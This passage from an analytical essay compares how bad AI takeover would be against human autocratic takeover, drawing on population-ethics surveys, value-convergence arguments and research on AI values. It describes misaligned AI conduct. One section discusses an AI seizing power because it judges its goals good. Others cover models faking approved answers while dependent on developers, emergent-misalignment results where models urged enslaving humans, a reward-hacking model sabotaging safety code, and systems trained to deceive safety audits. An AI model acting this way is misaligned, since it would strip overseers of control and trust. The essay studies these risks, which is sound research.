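The spread of answers in two sets of experiments by Caviola and colleagues is a more direct test. In one set, participants rated how much better or worse a world would be with one more person in it, from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better). In the other, they rated their preference between a smaller and a larger civilisation whose inhabitants were either all happy or all unhappy, from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger). The table gives mean answers, with standard deviations in brackets.

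| Question | Happy people | Unhappy people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Add one person to a million neutral people | 5.06 (0.99) | 3.08 (1.24) |
| Add one person to an empty world | 5.64 (1.16) | 2.38 (1.07) |
| Add one person to 10 billion neutral people | 4.74 (1.08) | 3.14 (0.99) |
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 (1.84) | 3.04 (1.99) |
| 1 million or 10 million people | 4.33 (1.93) | 2.56 (1.66) |
| 1 billion or 10 billion people | 3.71 (1.99) | 2.32 (1.49) |

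Participants thought adding one happy person was about as good as adding one unhappy person was bad, and they agreed about equally on both. For civilisations, their answers varied slightly more about unhappy populations than about happy ones at the smallest size, but much less at the largest. Participants leaned clearly towards one billion miserable people over ten billion, but they were divided over whether ten billion blissful people would be better than one billion.

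This is some evidence for asymmetric convergence at the scale that matters for a future ruler, but it has weaknesses. Answers near the end of a response scale have less room to vary, which may explain part of the smaller spread. Some participants also worried about overcrowding, even though the researchers had told them to assume it wouldn't be a problem.

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, asked participants whether various facts would count morally for or against a couple having a third child, or neither way. In two versions, with 232 and 186 participants, 87 and 90 per cent thought it would matter if the child's life would be full of pain and suffering. Slightly fewer, 78 or 79 per cent in both versions, thought it would matter if the life would be full of joy. Only 12.5 and 15.1 per cent thought the suffering would matter but the joy would not.

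The gap widened when Spears asked each participant about only one quality of life, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible to 10 for the best. His fitted lines imply that about 75 per cent would count the worst life as a reason against having the child, and about 53 per cent would count the best life as a reason in favour. Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, estimates from the graphs that the second figure is no more than about 47 per cent.

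Aaron thinks even the support for the good life is inflated. The parents in the story are undecided, perhaps because they fear the child will be ill or their other children will get less attention. Learning that the child will be happy would remove some of these worries. A participant could reasonably count that in favour of having the child without thinking that a happy life is itself a reason to create someone. Religious beliefs about having children could also affect the answers. If Aaron is right, people agree even less about the good life than Spears found, and the gap between agreement about the good life and agreement about the bad one is larger.

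An earlier study by Spears, which Caviola and colleagues summarise, found a similar gap. Sixty-nine per cent of participants thought a smaller population living bad lives was better than a larger one, but only 46 per cent thought a larger population living excellent lives was better than a smaller one. For merely good lives, the figure was 35 per cent. Here too, participants' comments suggest that some were thinking about overpopulation.

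All these questions compare amounts of happiness with amounts of suffering. None is about whether the best future would be full of worship, achievement, friendship or something nobody has thought of, though the philosophical arguments imply that people would disagree most about this. The surveys may therefore understate disagreement about the best future. They may also understate disagreement about suffering, because respondents are told who suffers and how much, and aren't asked whether the victims deserve it.

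Agreement in a survey can depend on who is excluded from the sample. In one experiment, Caviola and colleagues excluded participants who rejected the assumptions behind its happiness scale. Of 613 people, 67 refused to accept that lives below zero on the scale are not worth living, while 16 refused to accept that lives above zero are worth living. Some of the 67 may have been objecting to a judgement about other people's lives rather than denying that suffering is bad.

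The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, evaluated *Population ethical intuitions*. Reinstein, who managed the evaluation, called the paper a strong start but wanted follow-up work before drawing confident conclusions about what people in general think. That seems right, particularly for conclusions about how much people's views differ, which the experiments weren't designed to study.

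### Values across countries

Online workers in the United States share a language and much of a culture, whereas *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024) uses survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 national cultures between 1981 and 2022. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries' values had moved apart over that period, most sharply on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. Some social scientists had predicted that countries would come to share the values of Western democracies as they modernised.

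Countries with similar incomes tended to have similar values, but getting richer didn't have the same effect everywhere. *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a news summary of the study, compares Hong Kong with Canada. Income per person rose by similar amounts in both between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality grew faster in Canada, and teaching children to work hard became less important to people there but more important to people in Hong Kong.

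For asymmetric convergence, it matters whether the diverging values concern harms or ideals. Seven of them were views on whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified, and on how important it is for children to be obedient. Most of these concern what conduct a society should permit. Obedience is closer to an ideal, and some of the others involve possible harms, but none is about whether extreme suffering is bad.

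In a case of euthanasia, for example, two people can agree that a dying patient's agony is terrible and disagree about whether ending it justifies killing the patient. They would answer the survey differently even though they agree that the pain is bad, because they disagree about what may take priority over relieving it.

The study is therefore evidence against expecting people to agree about how to live just because they become richer and better connected. It can't show whether their views on suffering are also moving apart, and other values still need study, according to the news summary. Social change also differs from reflection, since new laws, new neighbours or television can change people's minds without improving their reasoning.

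### Did evolution make pain seem worse?

Psychologists often attribute the extra weight people give to suffering to negativity bias, the tendency for bad events to affect us more than equally good ones. For example, a racist remark can end a new friendship that began with an evening of kindness. If this explanation is right, people might agree about suffering because they share a bias, and might abandon part of that agreement once they noticed the bias.

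In *Rethinking the Negativity Bias*, Corns (2018) argues that psychologists should reject the negativity bias principle as it stands. The review that most of them cite says that bad is "stronger" than good, but it measures strength in many ways, including how long an effect lasts, how well people remember it and how much they think about it. The review counts slower processing of bad information as evidence of strength in one place and faster processing in another. With measures this flexible, almost any difference between good and bad could support the principle. Corns adds that many ordinary experiences are partly good and partly bad, which makes it hard to find a good and a bad of equal size to compare.

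If Corns is right, nobody can appeal to a general negativity bias either to support agreement about suffering or to dismiss it. There could still be a more specific bias about pain and pleasure, and the researcher Carl Shulman has suggested an evolutionary reason for one. A fatal injury ends all of an animal's chances to reproduce, while a single sexual encounter adds only one chance, so evolution may have made the pain of deadly injury more intense than the pleasure of orgasm. Shulman thinks much more intense pleasures are possible, and his default guess is that a unit of energy could produce as much pleasure as pain if each were produced as efficiently as possible. On this view, people who fully understood the extremes of both might stop giving suffering extra weight.

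The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the "evolutionary asymmetry objection" against suffering-focused ethics* accepts that death probably harmed our ancestors more than any single success helped them, but denies that this makes suffering and happiness morally symmetrical. Some people who have felt very intense pleasure still think that suffering matters more, even when they compare that pleasure with milder pain. Evolution may also have biased us the other way, making us too ready to believe that the good in life makes up for the bad, since animals that wanted to stay alive almost no matter what would have left more descendants.

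Another argument in the reply is that equal intensity wouldn't make pleasure and suffering morally equal, because nobody is harmed by the absence of a pleasure they don't need. This is a serious philosophical position, but many people reject it, and testimony from people who already hold it isn't strong evidence that others would come to accept it. The appeal to an opposite bias is a better argument, because if evolution distorted our judgements in both directions, we can't infer from that what people would conclude on reflection.

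The debunking argument could weaken agreement that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness, far more than it could weaken agreement that suffering is bad. Someone who learns that evolution made agony more intense than ecstasy might expect greater pleasures in future, and so accept more suffering in exchange for them, but would gain no reason to think that agony is harmless. Evolution also explains why we like pleasure, so if an evolutionary origin were enough to dismiss an attitude, we would lose our reasons to seek happiness as well as our reasons to prevent suffering.

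If humans agree about pain because their ancestors all had to avoid injury, an AI system with a different history has no similar reason to agree with them. It may still have learned what humans think about pain from their writing.

### Agreement between AI models

Researchers can ask AI models the same questions they ask people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, then fitted a scale of value to each model's choices. More capable models had more similar scales, which may mean that AI systems' values converge as the systems improve.

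Zhang and colleagues, in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), looked for disagreement instead. They generated situations in which a model had to favour one legitimate value over another, and compared the responses of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. This shows that models from different developers can respond very differently when values conflict, but not how often they disagree in general, because the researchers designed the situations to force hard choices.

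Neither study directly tests whether models agree more on harms than on ideals. A direct test would ask models from different developers matched questions about terrible and excellent futures, with equally large differences between the options, and compare how much the models agreed on each set. It should also separate the three strengths of agreement, since models could all call torture terrible but disagree about what would justify it.

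Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of human writing, in which people commonly condemn torture but disagree about the ideal society. Models could reproduce this pattern just by learning what people tend to say. Developers also train models to refuse cruel requests and often to stay neutral on contested political and religious questions, which could make the models agree on harms without any reflection.

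Comparing models before and after safety training would help to separate these causes. If the models agreed about harms only after the training, the developers' choices would probably explain the agreement. If they already agreed before it, the shared human writing they learned from could still be the cause, so researchers would also have to vary the training texts. If a model trained mostly on texts that praise cruelty still came to condemn it after long reasoning, that would be much stronger evidence of reflective convergence than any number of ordinary models giving the same answer.

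If current models condemn cruelty because safety training worked, their answers are weak evidence of how a misaligned system, in which that training failed, would act after a takeover. Such a system might also give the answers its developers wanted while it still needed their approval.

### From stated judgements to reflective ones

A few of the human experiments tried to make people think harder, and the results don't clearly support asymmetric convergence. Spears gave participants a short test of arithmetic problems with tempting wrong answers, which can make people think more carefully. Half took it before the question about the child and half afterwards. By Aaron's reading of the graphs, about 56 per cent of those who took the test first counted the best possible life as a reason for having the child, compared with about 38 per cent of the others. The test had no similar effect on judgements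 about bad lives. If anything, thinking carefully brought agreement about the good closer to agreement about the bad, although the statistical evidence is weak.

Caviola and colleagues told some participants to rely on intuition and others to deliberate. About half of the participants chose between happy populations. The others compared a civilisation of 1,000 people at −100 with one that contained the same 1,000 people plus another 1,000 who were also suffering, but less. Although the larger civilisation contained more suffering, they tended to prefer it, apparently because its average was better. Deliberation didn't significantly change this preference. But when the researchers asked them about the same issue in the abstract, they said that adding unhappy people was bad.

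Answers in that experiment varied less for unhappy populations than for happy ones, so by that measure people agreed more about suffering. But they tended to agree that it was better to add suffering people. Deliberation hardly changed the spread of answers. The standard deviation went from 1.92 to 1.90 for happy populations and from 1.41 to 1.51 for unhappy ones.

Telling someone to think carefully for a few minutes is a very weak form of reflection. The participants didn't learn anything new about extreme suffering, hear the best arguments on each side, or have to reconcile their conflicting answers. A better experiment would give people from different countries months to do all three, and measure how much they disagreed about the worst and best futures before and after. It would also need to ask what they would do with unchecked power, because someone can condemn suffering in a survey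 without giving anything up, even if they would benefit from it as a ruler.

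## How much positive value each kind of ruler would achieve

Two rulers could agree that torture is terrible and still each build a future the other would consider a waste. How much this matters depends on how specific the requirements for a great future are. Many rulers could provide peace, plenty and freedom without sharing anyone else's ideals, but MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse think a great future requires more than that.

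### A narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching a mostly-great future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew has a better chance if the island is large and near, if the ship can navigate towards it, or if a few people in small boats can get there on everyone's behalf. They think the island is small and far away, because a future can fall short of mostly-great in many ways, some of which its inhabitants would never notice.

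For example, a ruler could get the size of the population wrong. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, a small population of very happy people might achieve almost none of the value available. Critical-level views count a life as an improvement only if its wellbeing is above some threshold, so on these views a vast population of mildly happy people could be worse than having no people. A ruler could also be wrong about wellbeing. Today, the main theories of wellbeing mostly recommend the same things, such as money, health and education. But a civilisation that could design minds from scratch would have to choose between beings in constant bliss with no knowledge or friends and beings with rich, striving lives but less pleasure. Either choice would lose nearly all the possible value according to some theory of wellbeing.

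In the toy model described earlier, value is a product of independent factors, so one mistake of this kind is enough to lose most of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. They compare this to the life of a person who has everything except good mental health, which may be closer to an ordinary life than to the best one.

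This result depends heavily on multiplying the six factors. If value were their average instead, the same future would score 0.78 and count as mostly great. But a separate argument applies to views on which value grows in proportion to resources. A mostly-great future would then have to use almost everything within reach, and use it for something very specific, because most of the experiences one could create would be less than half as valuable per unit of resources as the best ones. Other views put a ceiling on value, and on some of these, one well-run galaxy might be enough to get close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill found it surprisingly hard to describe a plausible view that makes near-best futures easy to reach. Anyone who holds such a view should worry less about a ruler's ideals and more about whether the ruler is decent and competent.

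### Whether a ruler would aim at it

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. If the demanding kind of convergence described earlier were normal, even a global dictator would aim at a mostly-great future. A surprising number of people who read early drafts of Forethought's essay believed this.

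Forethought thinks such widespread, accurate and motivating convergence is unlikely. People with very different ideals agree today that health and wealth are good, but largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty of both, people have to decide what to use them for. The moral progress of recent centuries isn't very reassuring either. People judge it by modern values, so history would look like progress whichever values had prevailed. Much of it also happened because mistreated groups protested and organised, which chickens and digital minds designed never to complain can't do.

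Superintelligent advisers could help a ruler reflect for the equivalent of millions of years, but only if the ruler wants open-ended advice, which he may not. Forethought draws a comparison with politicians, who choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. It also imagines someone who is buying a birthday present and suspects that endless ethical reflection would persuade them to spend the money on strangers instead. Most people would buy the present anyway. A dictator has even less reason to listen to such advice, because nobody can force him to.

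A more hopeful argument is that selfish wants can be fully satisfied. A participant in one online discussion claimed that a hundredth of a galaxy would more than satisfy the selfish desires of everyone now alive, so a ruler with billions of galaxies would have almost all of them left for other purposes. Even a weak preference for doing good might then determine how nearly everything is used. Forethought partly agrees, but notes that some selfish wants have no limit. A ruler might want endless copies of himself, more shrines to his image, or more galaxies to collect. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. This is weak evidence, partly because they reinvest most of their income. Forethought guesses that giving might be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend.

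Its main argument applies whether or not there are moral facts. If there are, most people would probably find the truth about what is best strange, and they might refuse to learn it, or learn it and not act on it. If there aren't, reflection doesn't settle the "free parameters" of an ideal future. The second half seems stronger, since a patient ruler might be persuaded of a strange conclusion one step at a time.

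If people can trade, a very good future doesn't require most of them to converge on the right view. Forethought thinks that a minority as small as one person in a million might be able to achieve such a future through trade, for instance by leaving the Milky Way to people with ordinary ideals and taking distant galaxies that few others wanted. Takeovers largely prevent this. If one person in a thousand would reach the right view, a ruling group of ten has only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person.

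A regime that starts badly might not improve over time, either. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI system to imitate him closely, and filling the government, police and army with copies. Rulers have always died and left power to people with somewhat different values, but these copies could keep ruling with Stalin's values.

### Three scenarios

How AI and human rulers compare depends on whose values would converge with whose. The table gives invented figures for Forethought's three scenarios. Each figure is the share of the best achievable positive value that a ruler would realise, judged by the values you would hold after reflection.

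| Scenario | Human ruler | AI ruler | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Almost nobody converges with you | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 points |
| Humans converge, AI systems don't | 50% | 0.1% | 49.9 points |
| Many kinds of mind converge | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The gap is large only in the second scenario. In the first, a human ruler's ideal is as worthless to you as an AI system's, even though you and that ruler are both human. In the third, both rulers do fairly well.

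Forethought doubts the second scenario, in which humans converge but AI systems don't, because the target is narrow. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead billions of people to exactly the same ideal, so if humans did converge, something else would have to explain it. Perhaps the arguments for one view are much better than those for any other, or perhaps meta-ethical hedonism is right. Better arguments could persuade AI systems too, but if convergence depends on experiences that AI systems lack, humans could converge when AI systems don't.

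Even a fairly small chance of the second scenario matters, because the gap between the two rulers is about five times as large there as in the third. Suppose you give the second scenario a 10 per cent chance and the other two 45 per cent each. The human ruler's expected share is then 27.5 per cent and the AI ruler's is 18.1 per cent. Slightly more than half of that difference comes from the second scenario.

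These figures also assume that the rulers reflect and act on their conclusions, which can matter as much as whether they are human or AI. Suppose that in the third scenario a human ruler has a one in five chance of doing so, an AI ruler has an even chance, and either achieves 0.1 per cent otherwise. The human's expected share then falls to about 10 per cent and the AI's to about 20 per cent, which reverses the ranking.

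### Who would be nicer

In a rough research note published for feedback, Davidson compares the characters of the two rulers, beginning with the average person and the average AI system. Evolution favoured selfishness when our ancestors could get away with it, and people still often gain from it. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour. They can monitor a system constantly and even inspect some of its thinking, which no parent or government can do with a person. Davidson thought the AI models of early 2025 were already more patient, honest and selfless than people, and he expected future systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human.

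Davidson admits that this may not last. Developers might accidentally reward superhuman systems for tricking them, although trusted systems might help them supervise slightly more capable ones. Future training may also consist mostly of tasks that a program scores, such as writing software. That could produce drives to make progress every minute, use resources well and avoid anything the task doesn't strictly require. A ruler with those drives might fill the future with something of almost no value to humans. He still expects some training in kindness to have an effect, so he thinks such systems might waste much of the future but also create a lot of value.

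One commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's note objected that people act less kindly than they talk, and expected AI systems to behave much as humans do if given the same opportunities and incentives. Another guessed that Anthropic's model Claude was more altruistic than the median Western person in simulated games, but pointed out that the models had nothing to gain or lose. A ruler has a great deal to gain, so good behaviour in these games is weak evidence of how a model would rule.

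### What a takeover reveals about the ruler

The relevant comparison is between the people and AI systems that would seize power, since most people and perhaps most AI systems never would. Davidson thinks that those who would are probably worse than average, and that this could weaken the case for AI more than the case for humans, because we know less about what AI systems will value. We know roughly how human values vary, but an AI system's values could be excellent or completely alien.

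Suppose, as an invented example, that people's values average 50 on some moral scale, with a standard deviation of 10, and AI systems' values average 60, with a standard deviation of 30. Both follow a bell curve, and only those who score below 30 seize power. The AI systems are better on average, but those that seize power average about 14, compared with about 26 for the people who do, because the wider spread puts more AI systems far below the threshold.

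Davidson then explains why a threshold like this is misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends less on their ultimate goals than on whether they respect laws, property and other people's freedom. An AI system could want a wonderful future and take over to bring it about. Davidson thinks a takeover would be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI corrigible, meaning willing to accept human correction and control, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

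Suppose, in the same example, that the 2 per cent of each group who most want power seize it, and that wanting power has a correlation of only 0.1 with having bad values. The AI rulers then average about 53 and the human rulers about 48. If the correlation is 0.3, the AI rulers average about 38 and the human rulers about 43. So a fairly weak link between wanting power and having bad values is enough to reverse the ranking, and nobody knows how strong the link would be in AI systems capable of a takeover.

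The link could also be much stronger in humans. Davidson expects a person who seizes the world to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy). If the correlation is 0.8 for humans and 0.2 for AI systems, human rulers average about 31 and AI rulers about 46. However, such people often mistreat others to get ahead, which someone who already rules a world of abundance has less reason to do. Davidson also treats sadism and revenge as points against human rulers.

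The rulers would also differ in competence, which Davidson calls "a very big deal". He expects any AI system able to take over to be clever enough to avoid enormous mistakes that a human ruler might make, such as mishandling threats. But human autocrats would have AI systems of their own, and he accepts that an autocrat who followed their advice could do equally well. So competence counts against human rulers only to the extent that they ignore good advice.

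Overall, he leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. This tentative judgement covers the whole comparison, including cruelty, so it doesn't imply that AI rulers would achieve more positive value. A decent ruler could still achieve far less value than is possible if only a narrow range of outcomes is very good.

### Replies about alien goals

Davidson doubts that AI systems will have truly alien goals, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI systems learn. A commenter on Davidson's note replied that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, often produces goals quite different from the ones its trainers wanted. For example, a system meant to identify tumours had learned to identify measuring rulers.

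Someone else replied that this shows AI systems can learn the wrong goals, but not that humans would find those goals incomprehensible. The first commenter conceded this but still expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder for humans to recognise, though they said they had no strong evidence for it. Some indirect evidence is that researchers often fail when they try to replace part of a network with a module that matches their plain-language account of what the part does.

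Whether we can understand an AI system's goal matters little for how much positive value it would achieve. A future full of measuring sticks would be easy to understand but worthless. Davidson's argument depends on AI systems learning goals that are good by human standards, which he thinks developers will largely achieve. Another commenter thought he might be right if training continued to consist mainly of imitating human text with a little feedback from people, but expected a shift towards rewarding outcomes. The commenter thought this shift would make takeover more likely and give the AI systems that took over worse values.

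According to one reply, someone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare worlds that narrowly fail to solve it with worlds that narrowly succeed. AI systems in the worlds that narrowly fail are more likely to have kept some human values, so the average AI takeover may be worse than the ones that extra work would prevent.

### Replies about extinction

The commenter who raised misgeneralised goals also argued that AI rulers are much more likely than human rulers to wipe out humanity, since almost no competent human wants that. An opponent pointed out that no human has ever had enough power to test this. The opponent's example was Hitler, who needed the cooperation of his inner circle and his armies, but might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI system he preferred.

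The reply was that even a tyrant wants other people's love, or at least their fear, and that if people survive, there is some hope of a better future. The opponent thought AI companions could be funnier, kinder and more attractive than human ones, so a callous dictator might not miss us. It is hard to know who is right about that. But the hope of a better future is weaker if the dictator never dies and can design subjects who adore him.

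*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that an AI takeover wouldn't necessarily cause literal human extinction, and that for most purposes a 10 per cent chance of extinction is little different from a 90 per cent chance. Even if everyone survived, humans would have lost power and the future would probably be much less good. Killing eight billion people would be an atrocity under either ruler, but most of the long-run value depends on what happens to the rest of the universe. An AI system could spare everyone on Earth and still do nothing worthwhile with the other galaxies. If it killed everyone instead, MacAskill notes that it would probably build a civilisation of its own. We can call that a long-run loss of positive value only if we judge that its civilisation would be worse than ours.

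Davidson's arguments did not persuade the commenter who recalled earlier discussions in favour of human takeover. After reading the note, the commenter said they thought human takeover would be better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. They also thought people were reading "might be worse" in the title as "will be worse on average".

### Published estimates

Few people have put numbers on the comparison, and those who have use different baselines. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. According to Forethought, he raised his estimate to close to 10 per cent because of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5 and 10 per cent after further analysis. He puts the value of AI takeover at roughly zero. If human autocracy does no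 better than the average future in which humanity survives, the two outcomes differ by at most about 10 percentage points, and both lose at least nine-tenths of the achievable value.

In an online debate, one participant who had thought about the question for about a day estimated that AI systems that took over would achieve 10 to 30 per cent of the value that human control would, compared with 50 to 90 per cent for aliens. The baseline was human control in general, so the ratio for a human autocrat would presumably be more favourable to AI. Another participant valued misaligned AI systems built immediately at 15 per cent of aligned ones, but valued aligned systems built a century later at only 50 per cent, because this participant cared especially about people and communities that exist now. The second participant's percentages are not shares of the best achievable future.

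One person guessed that takeover by a roughly random person or group could lose as little as 20 or 30 per cent of the future's value, or could make the future far worse than nothing. Another replied that securing even 1 per cent of the value is like getting the first 999 digits of a 1,000-digit combination right, so a ruler who managed that would probably get most of the rest. If so, an estimate that a ruler would achieve 20 per cent of the value is best understood as roughly a one in five chance of near-complete success, since hardly any ruler would achieve an intermediate share.

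A forum exchange about coups shows how much can depend on such a ratio. One side argued that preventing AI-enabled coups would be valuable even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people work on it. A critic replied that, if so, a coup might be good. If AI takeover loses all of the future's value, human takeover loses 10 per cent and a future without either loses none, then a coup that rules out AI takeover is an improvement whenever the chance of AI takeover would otherwise exceed 10 per cent.

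This assumes that a coup is equally likely to replace either kind of future. Defenders of the original argument pointed out that if AI systems seize a country and hand it to the person who gave the orders, alignment is probably working, and AI takeover was unlikely in the first place. If the chance of AI takeover in such worlds was 5 per cent, the coup loses 10 per cent of the value to avoid an expected loss of 5 per cent. Others thought that people careless enough to allow a coup had probably neglected alignment too, or that misaligned AI systems might keep the new leader as a figurehead until they no longer needed him. Plotters would also make AI takeover more likely by training systems to hide their loyalties and pass safety audits dishonestly. If a 5 per cent chance of AI takeover remained after the coup, the coup's expected loss would rise from 10 to 14.5 per cent.

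The ratio also does not determine how much value is at stake. If a future without any takeover achieved all possible value and an AI ruler achieved none, "a tenth as bad" would mean that a human autocrat achieved 90 per cent. If a future without takeover achieved only 10 per cent, as in MacAskill's upper estimate, and the AI again achieved none, the same ratio would give the autocrat 9 per cent.

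## Suffering that a ruler wants

A ruler could waste nearly all of the future without hurting anyone. Some rulers would do worse, because they want certain people to suffer. Such wishes may matter more in future than they have so far. Most of the harm in the world still comes from disease, hunger and accidents, which nobody intends. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that technology gives people increasing control over such harms, so outcomes depend more on what the powerful want.

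Buhler's *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* uses "sadism" in the same broad sense as the comparison so far, which includes wanting people to suffer because they deserve it. The term doesn't cover cruelty used only to get something else, such as obedience.

Buhler thinks it very unlikely, by default, that any agent would create suffering on an astronomical scale out of sadism. An agent would have to be sadistic and gain power. Its sadism would then have to survive whatever reflection it did and extend to far more victims than its personal enemies. Human and AI rulers differ at each of these steps.

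### People who want others to suffer

Psychologists often add sadism, or cruelty for pleasure, to the dark triad of narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) uses "malevolent" for people with high levels of these traits. Of the four, only sadism is itself a wish for others to suffer. A psychopath who feels nothing for his victims may hurt them when it is useful to him and lose interest when it isn't.

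The belief that some people deserve to suffer is much more common. Most people see punishment as at least partly retributive, but they want to punish relatively few people, and not with endless agony. Ideological fanaticism can remove both limits. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes a fanatic as someone who is absolutely certain of an ideology, divides humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any means to win, including violence. Such a person may think that everyone who rejects the ideology deserves extreme punishment.

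The same work reports a survey about eternal punishment in the United States, the UK, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Participants said how far they agreed that, if hell didn't exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Because people often agree with survey statements carelessly, the researchers counted only participants who also chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should feel unbearable pain, and who said separately that at least 1 per cent of humanity, or about 80 million people, deserves this.

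Between 11 and 14 per cent of participants in the US, the UK and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Religion can't be the whole explanation, since most people in China are atheist or agnostic. Another version of the question, closer to a ruler's situation, asked whether participants would create such a system themselves if they could. Between 7 and 11 per cent said yes and met the other two conditions in the first three countries, as did 16 to 23 per cent in the other three.

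These figures probably overstate how many people would do it. The questions were abstract, agreeing had no consequences, and some of the wording may have changed in translation. The participants came from online panels that don't represent their countries, and only 1,084 of the 3,082 people surveyed met the criteria for inclusion. But even if nine in ten of the people who wanted hell to exist would refuse to torture anyone, that would leave about one in a hundred adults in the US and the UK.

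Wanting hell to exist correlated at only 0.25 with scores on a sadism questionnaire. Enjoyment of cruelty therefore explains little of the support for eternal punishment, and screening leaders for dark traits would miss many people who support it.

### AI systems that might want it

An AI system with truly alien goals would have no reason to want suffering. If it wanted as many measuring sticks as possible, it might kill everyone to get at the materials, but it would gain nothing from their pain.

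However, current language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of torturers, vengeful gods and fictional villains, and they can imitate all of them. In July 2025 Grok, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced extreme antisemitic and racist messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Davidson thought AI goals would be less alien than people fear because models learn human concepts, but those concepts include cruelty and revenge.

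Training on a narrow task can bring out a character like this by accident. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The examples contained nothing about cruelty or power. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, including what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They included claims that AI should enslave humans and admiration for Nazi leaders. The original model never answered like this. On a larger set of questions, the trained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

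Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself, as if the model had learned to play a character who secretly harms people.

Later papers, two of them by Betley and colleagues, report the same effect:

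- Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used bad medical advice, reckless financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers were misaligned.
- Wang and colleagues (2025), in OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a pattern of activity inside the model that was strongest on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model misaligned. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model.
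- Betley and colleagues, in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), trained a model on 90 harmless personal details that matched Hitler's, such as a love of Wagner. No single detail identified him, but the model took on his persona and became broadly misaligned.
- An extended version of the original study, which Betley and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50 per cent of cases.

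In all of these experiments, the researchers chose training material that they expected to cause trouble. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, the model also became more deceptive, and in one test it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12 per cent of the time.

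None of these rates measures a wish for suffering, because answers that praise a dictator, give dangerous advice or express a desire for power all count as misaligned. The rates also don't suggest a stable goal. A model with the goal of making people suffer wouldn't give ordinary answers four times out of five, unless it was hiding that goal. A better test would give the model repeated choices in which causing suffering meant giving up another goal, vary the wording, and check whether it made the same choices after long reasoning.

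The experiments are still evidence against the idea that a misaligned system's goals would be random. When training pushes a model away from the character its developers intended, it can start acting like a human villain, because human writing describes villains in such detail. Nobody knows whether this would also happen in a system capable of taking over the world, whose goals might come mostly from later training on long tasks.

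### Spite as a bargaining advantage

Between 2021 and early 2024 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that works to prevent s-risks, studied how AI systems might become spiteful. Macé and colleagues (2023), whose definition Buhler quotes, call an agent spiteful if, in at least some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. Training could reward spite because it can be an advantage in bargaining.

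Suppose two AI systems have to split 10 points. One proposes a split, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. If the second system cares only about its own points, it will accept 1 point rather than get nothing, so a proposer that knows this will offer 1. A spiteful system values each outcome at its own points minus *s* times the proposer's points, so it will refuse any offer below 10*s*/(1 + *s*). That minimum is about 3.3 points if *s* is 0.5, and 5 points if *s* is 1. When proposers can tell which kind of system they face, the spiteful one earns more, and training that rewards points will favour it.

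This argument is about what training could favour, but training could produce the same behaviour without spite. A system might simply learn to refuse low offers. After a takeover, no rivals would be left to make offers, so the system would have no use for the habit. Only a system that had come to want others to lose as an end in itself would have a reason to keep making them lose.

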